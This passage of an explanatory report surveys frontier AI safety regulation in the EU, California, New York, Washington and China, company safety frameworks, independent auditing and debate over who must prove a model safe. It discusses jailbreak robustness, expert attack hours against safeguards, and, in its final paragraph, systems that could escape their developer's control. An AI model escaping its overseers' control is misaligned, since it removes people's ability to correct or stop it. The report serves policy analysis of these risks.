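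Providers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is more explicit about attackers than the Act is, requiring safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Each signatory writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model meets those criteria. This is fairly close to a safety case, except that the company sets the standard and does not have to wait for approval.

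A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. Unless it follows a European standard instead, Article 55 requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. This is a real duty to demonstrate something to a regulator, but it concerns whether the company evaluates and mitigates risks adequately, and the company need not wait for the Commission's answer before release.

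Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026). The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a failed demonstration could eventually take a product off the market.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report critical safety incidents.

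Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Their reports must include the results of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these matters.

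None of this sets a standard the model must meet. If a developer honestly reported that an expert could break its safeguards in ten minutes, SB 53 would still allow the release unless the developer's own framework ruled it out. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 covers few rare failures. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This definition excludes a chatbot that kills 365 people a year by recommending a fatal drug dose to one person a day, because each death is a separate incident.

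New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough and negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to publish risk frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules, so it could still make the duties more specific.

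### Washington

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but the federal government has stopped a model without one. In June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted them within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The episode also gave other developers no standard of evidence to prepare for.

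The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could suspend development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Under that wording, the government would have to find such a risk before suspending development, so a developer with no evidence of safety could continue.

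Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University said the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### China

China has gone furthest in setting pass marks. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set out how to test such a service, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

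Under the 2024 document, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions from a separate bank of questions it ought to refuse. The tests cover many kinds of forbidden content, including political content, and are not mainly about weapons or loss of control.

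These numbers help catch a badly built chatbot but have almost no bearing on rare failures. A model that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in 20 would fail about 50 of the 1,000 questions and still pass comfortably. The tolerated failure rate of one in ten is 100 million times higher than one in a billion. A fixed bank of questions also doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to cause a failure.

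| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Must a regulator agree before release? | Failure rate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No, from December 2027 | Not for most stand-alone systems | None |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Yes | No | None |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | No | None |
| China, public generative AI | Yes | In practice, for many services | Up to 10% of test answers |
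| Venice proposal of 2024 | Never adopted | States could require it | None, but the case must be quantitative |

### What companies count as adequate

California and the EU code both rely on frameworks that companies write, so what counts as an adequate safeguard depends largely on how each company defines it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same period required safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case for a dangerous capability is adequate.

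All three companies committed to more than SB 53 requires, but they interpret the terms themselves. None of these definitions sets a minimum number of expert hours or a minimum cost for a jailbreak. A framework that required, say, 100 hours of failed expert attacks on the final version would have made OpenAI wait for another test of GPT-5.5, because AISI had been unable to check its repaired safeguards.

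A company may also write one framework for the regulator and another for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not easily game.

### Independent auditing

Outside experts could at least verify developers' safety and security claims, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These auditors would have deep access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes and staff. The audits would cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, the two halves of the 2023 demand, as well as information security and social harms such as addiction.

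Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation. Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They state that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors could not provide them if a law required them now.

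An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding would therefore list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, like the body that oversees American accounting firms.

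This would have caught some of the earlier failures. For example, an auditor with access to configuration records might have noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors. But auditors need a standard. If a company claims only that its safeguards are "sufficient", auditors can confirm that the tests took place and that the company reported them accurately, but they must decide for themselves whether seven hours of resistance is enough.

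### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would give the government much more power over such decisions (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

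The last element is the most relevant to robustness. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and matching requirements for safety and security, and could block the training or deployment of a model that exceeded a threshold without meeting them. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the agency could do so even if the model posed no imminent risk. This resembles the Venice framework and would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least above the thresholds.

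Anthropic's own draft bill, which it had shown to congressional offices that autumn, was much weaker. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could have blocked only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To block one, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes an Anthropic lobbyist, who replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language.

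The difference matters most when evidence is poor. Suppose nobody can tell whether a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is one in 100 or one in a million. The draft bill would let the developer release the model because the government could not show an imminent danger, whereas a rule requiring the developer to show that the risk is low would prevent the release.

Under Amodei's plan, the agency would still have to decide what evidence is enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government the power to block models. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that the current science of risk assessment will make contested judgement calls unavoidable. Lifland would rather slow development by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could enforce such a cap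 without agreeing on whether any particular model was safe.

### Who should have to prove what

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof point to aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it flies passengers, sells a drug or starts a reactor. The developer knows the most about its product, profits from its release and can pay for the tests, while others would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Some in the Trump administration have considered such a requirement. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible clearance system for frontier models to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

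Those industries have accepted methods of showing safety, which weakens the comparison. Drug companies know they must run controlled trials, and engineers understand an aircraft's design well enough for limited testing to support their judgement. AI developers have no equivalent, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods illustrate. Without an accepted test, a regulator might approve whatever a company submits, or refuse for reasons the company could not have foreseen.

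But medicine also shows that regulators can require evidence before release without demanding proof that rare failures never happen. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above one in 1,000. Regulators accept this and keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale. An AI regulator could likewise require existing tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and have the power to withdraw a model. This approach works less well for a harm so large that even one occurrence would be intolerable.

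David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, objects mainly to the cost. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes the argument that assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that a business making many small custom models cannot. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion and half at one with $10 million.

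Amodei answers that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That depends on where the law sets the threshold. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objects that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 100 times below the computing used for today's leading models. This is a good argument against that threshold but a much weaker one against SB 53's heaviest duties, since a company with revenue above $500 million can afford an audit. Exempting small developers is also risky, because some of them release downloadable models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

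Sacks also doubts that new rules are needed. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down if their models frightened them, and argued that they already faced enormous product liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Amodei wants to keep that liability but does not think it is enough, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Liability also works poorly for the worst harms. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the remaining $900 billion.

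The remaining objection is that strict proof would amount to a ban. Sacks calls pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues, and predicts in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that China would win while American models waited years for approval. If a regulator insisted on direct evidence that failures were rarer than one in a trillion, testing would take 95 years even at 1,000 tests a second. Some politicians would welcome a ban on the most powerful systems. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed one with Senator Bernie Sanders, called for it again in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

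Supporters of a middle course would make the required evidence depend on what a model can do. A model that cannot help with weapons or serious cyberattacks would need only the limited testing that the Venice participants proposed for models below their thresholds. A model that can help with these might have to pass something like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard and then withstand attacks by experts for a stated number of hours. Companies could meet these requirements now, and a frontier developer could easily afford to. Nobody yet knows how to produce the evidence for a system that could escape its developer's control, so a graduated rule would stop the deployment of such a system, and perhaps its training, until somebody did.
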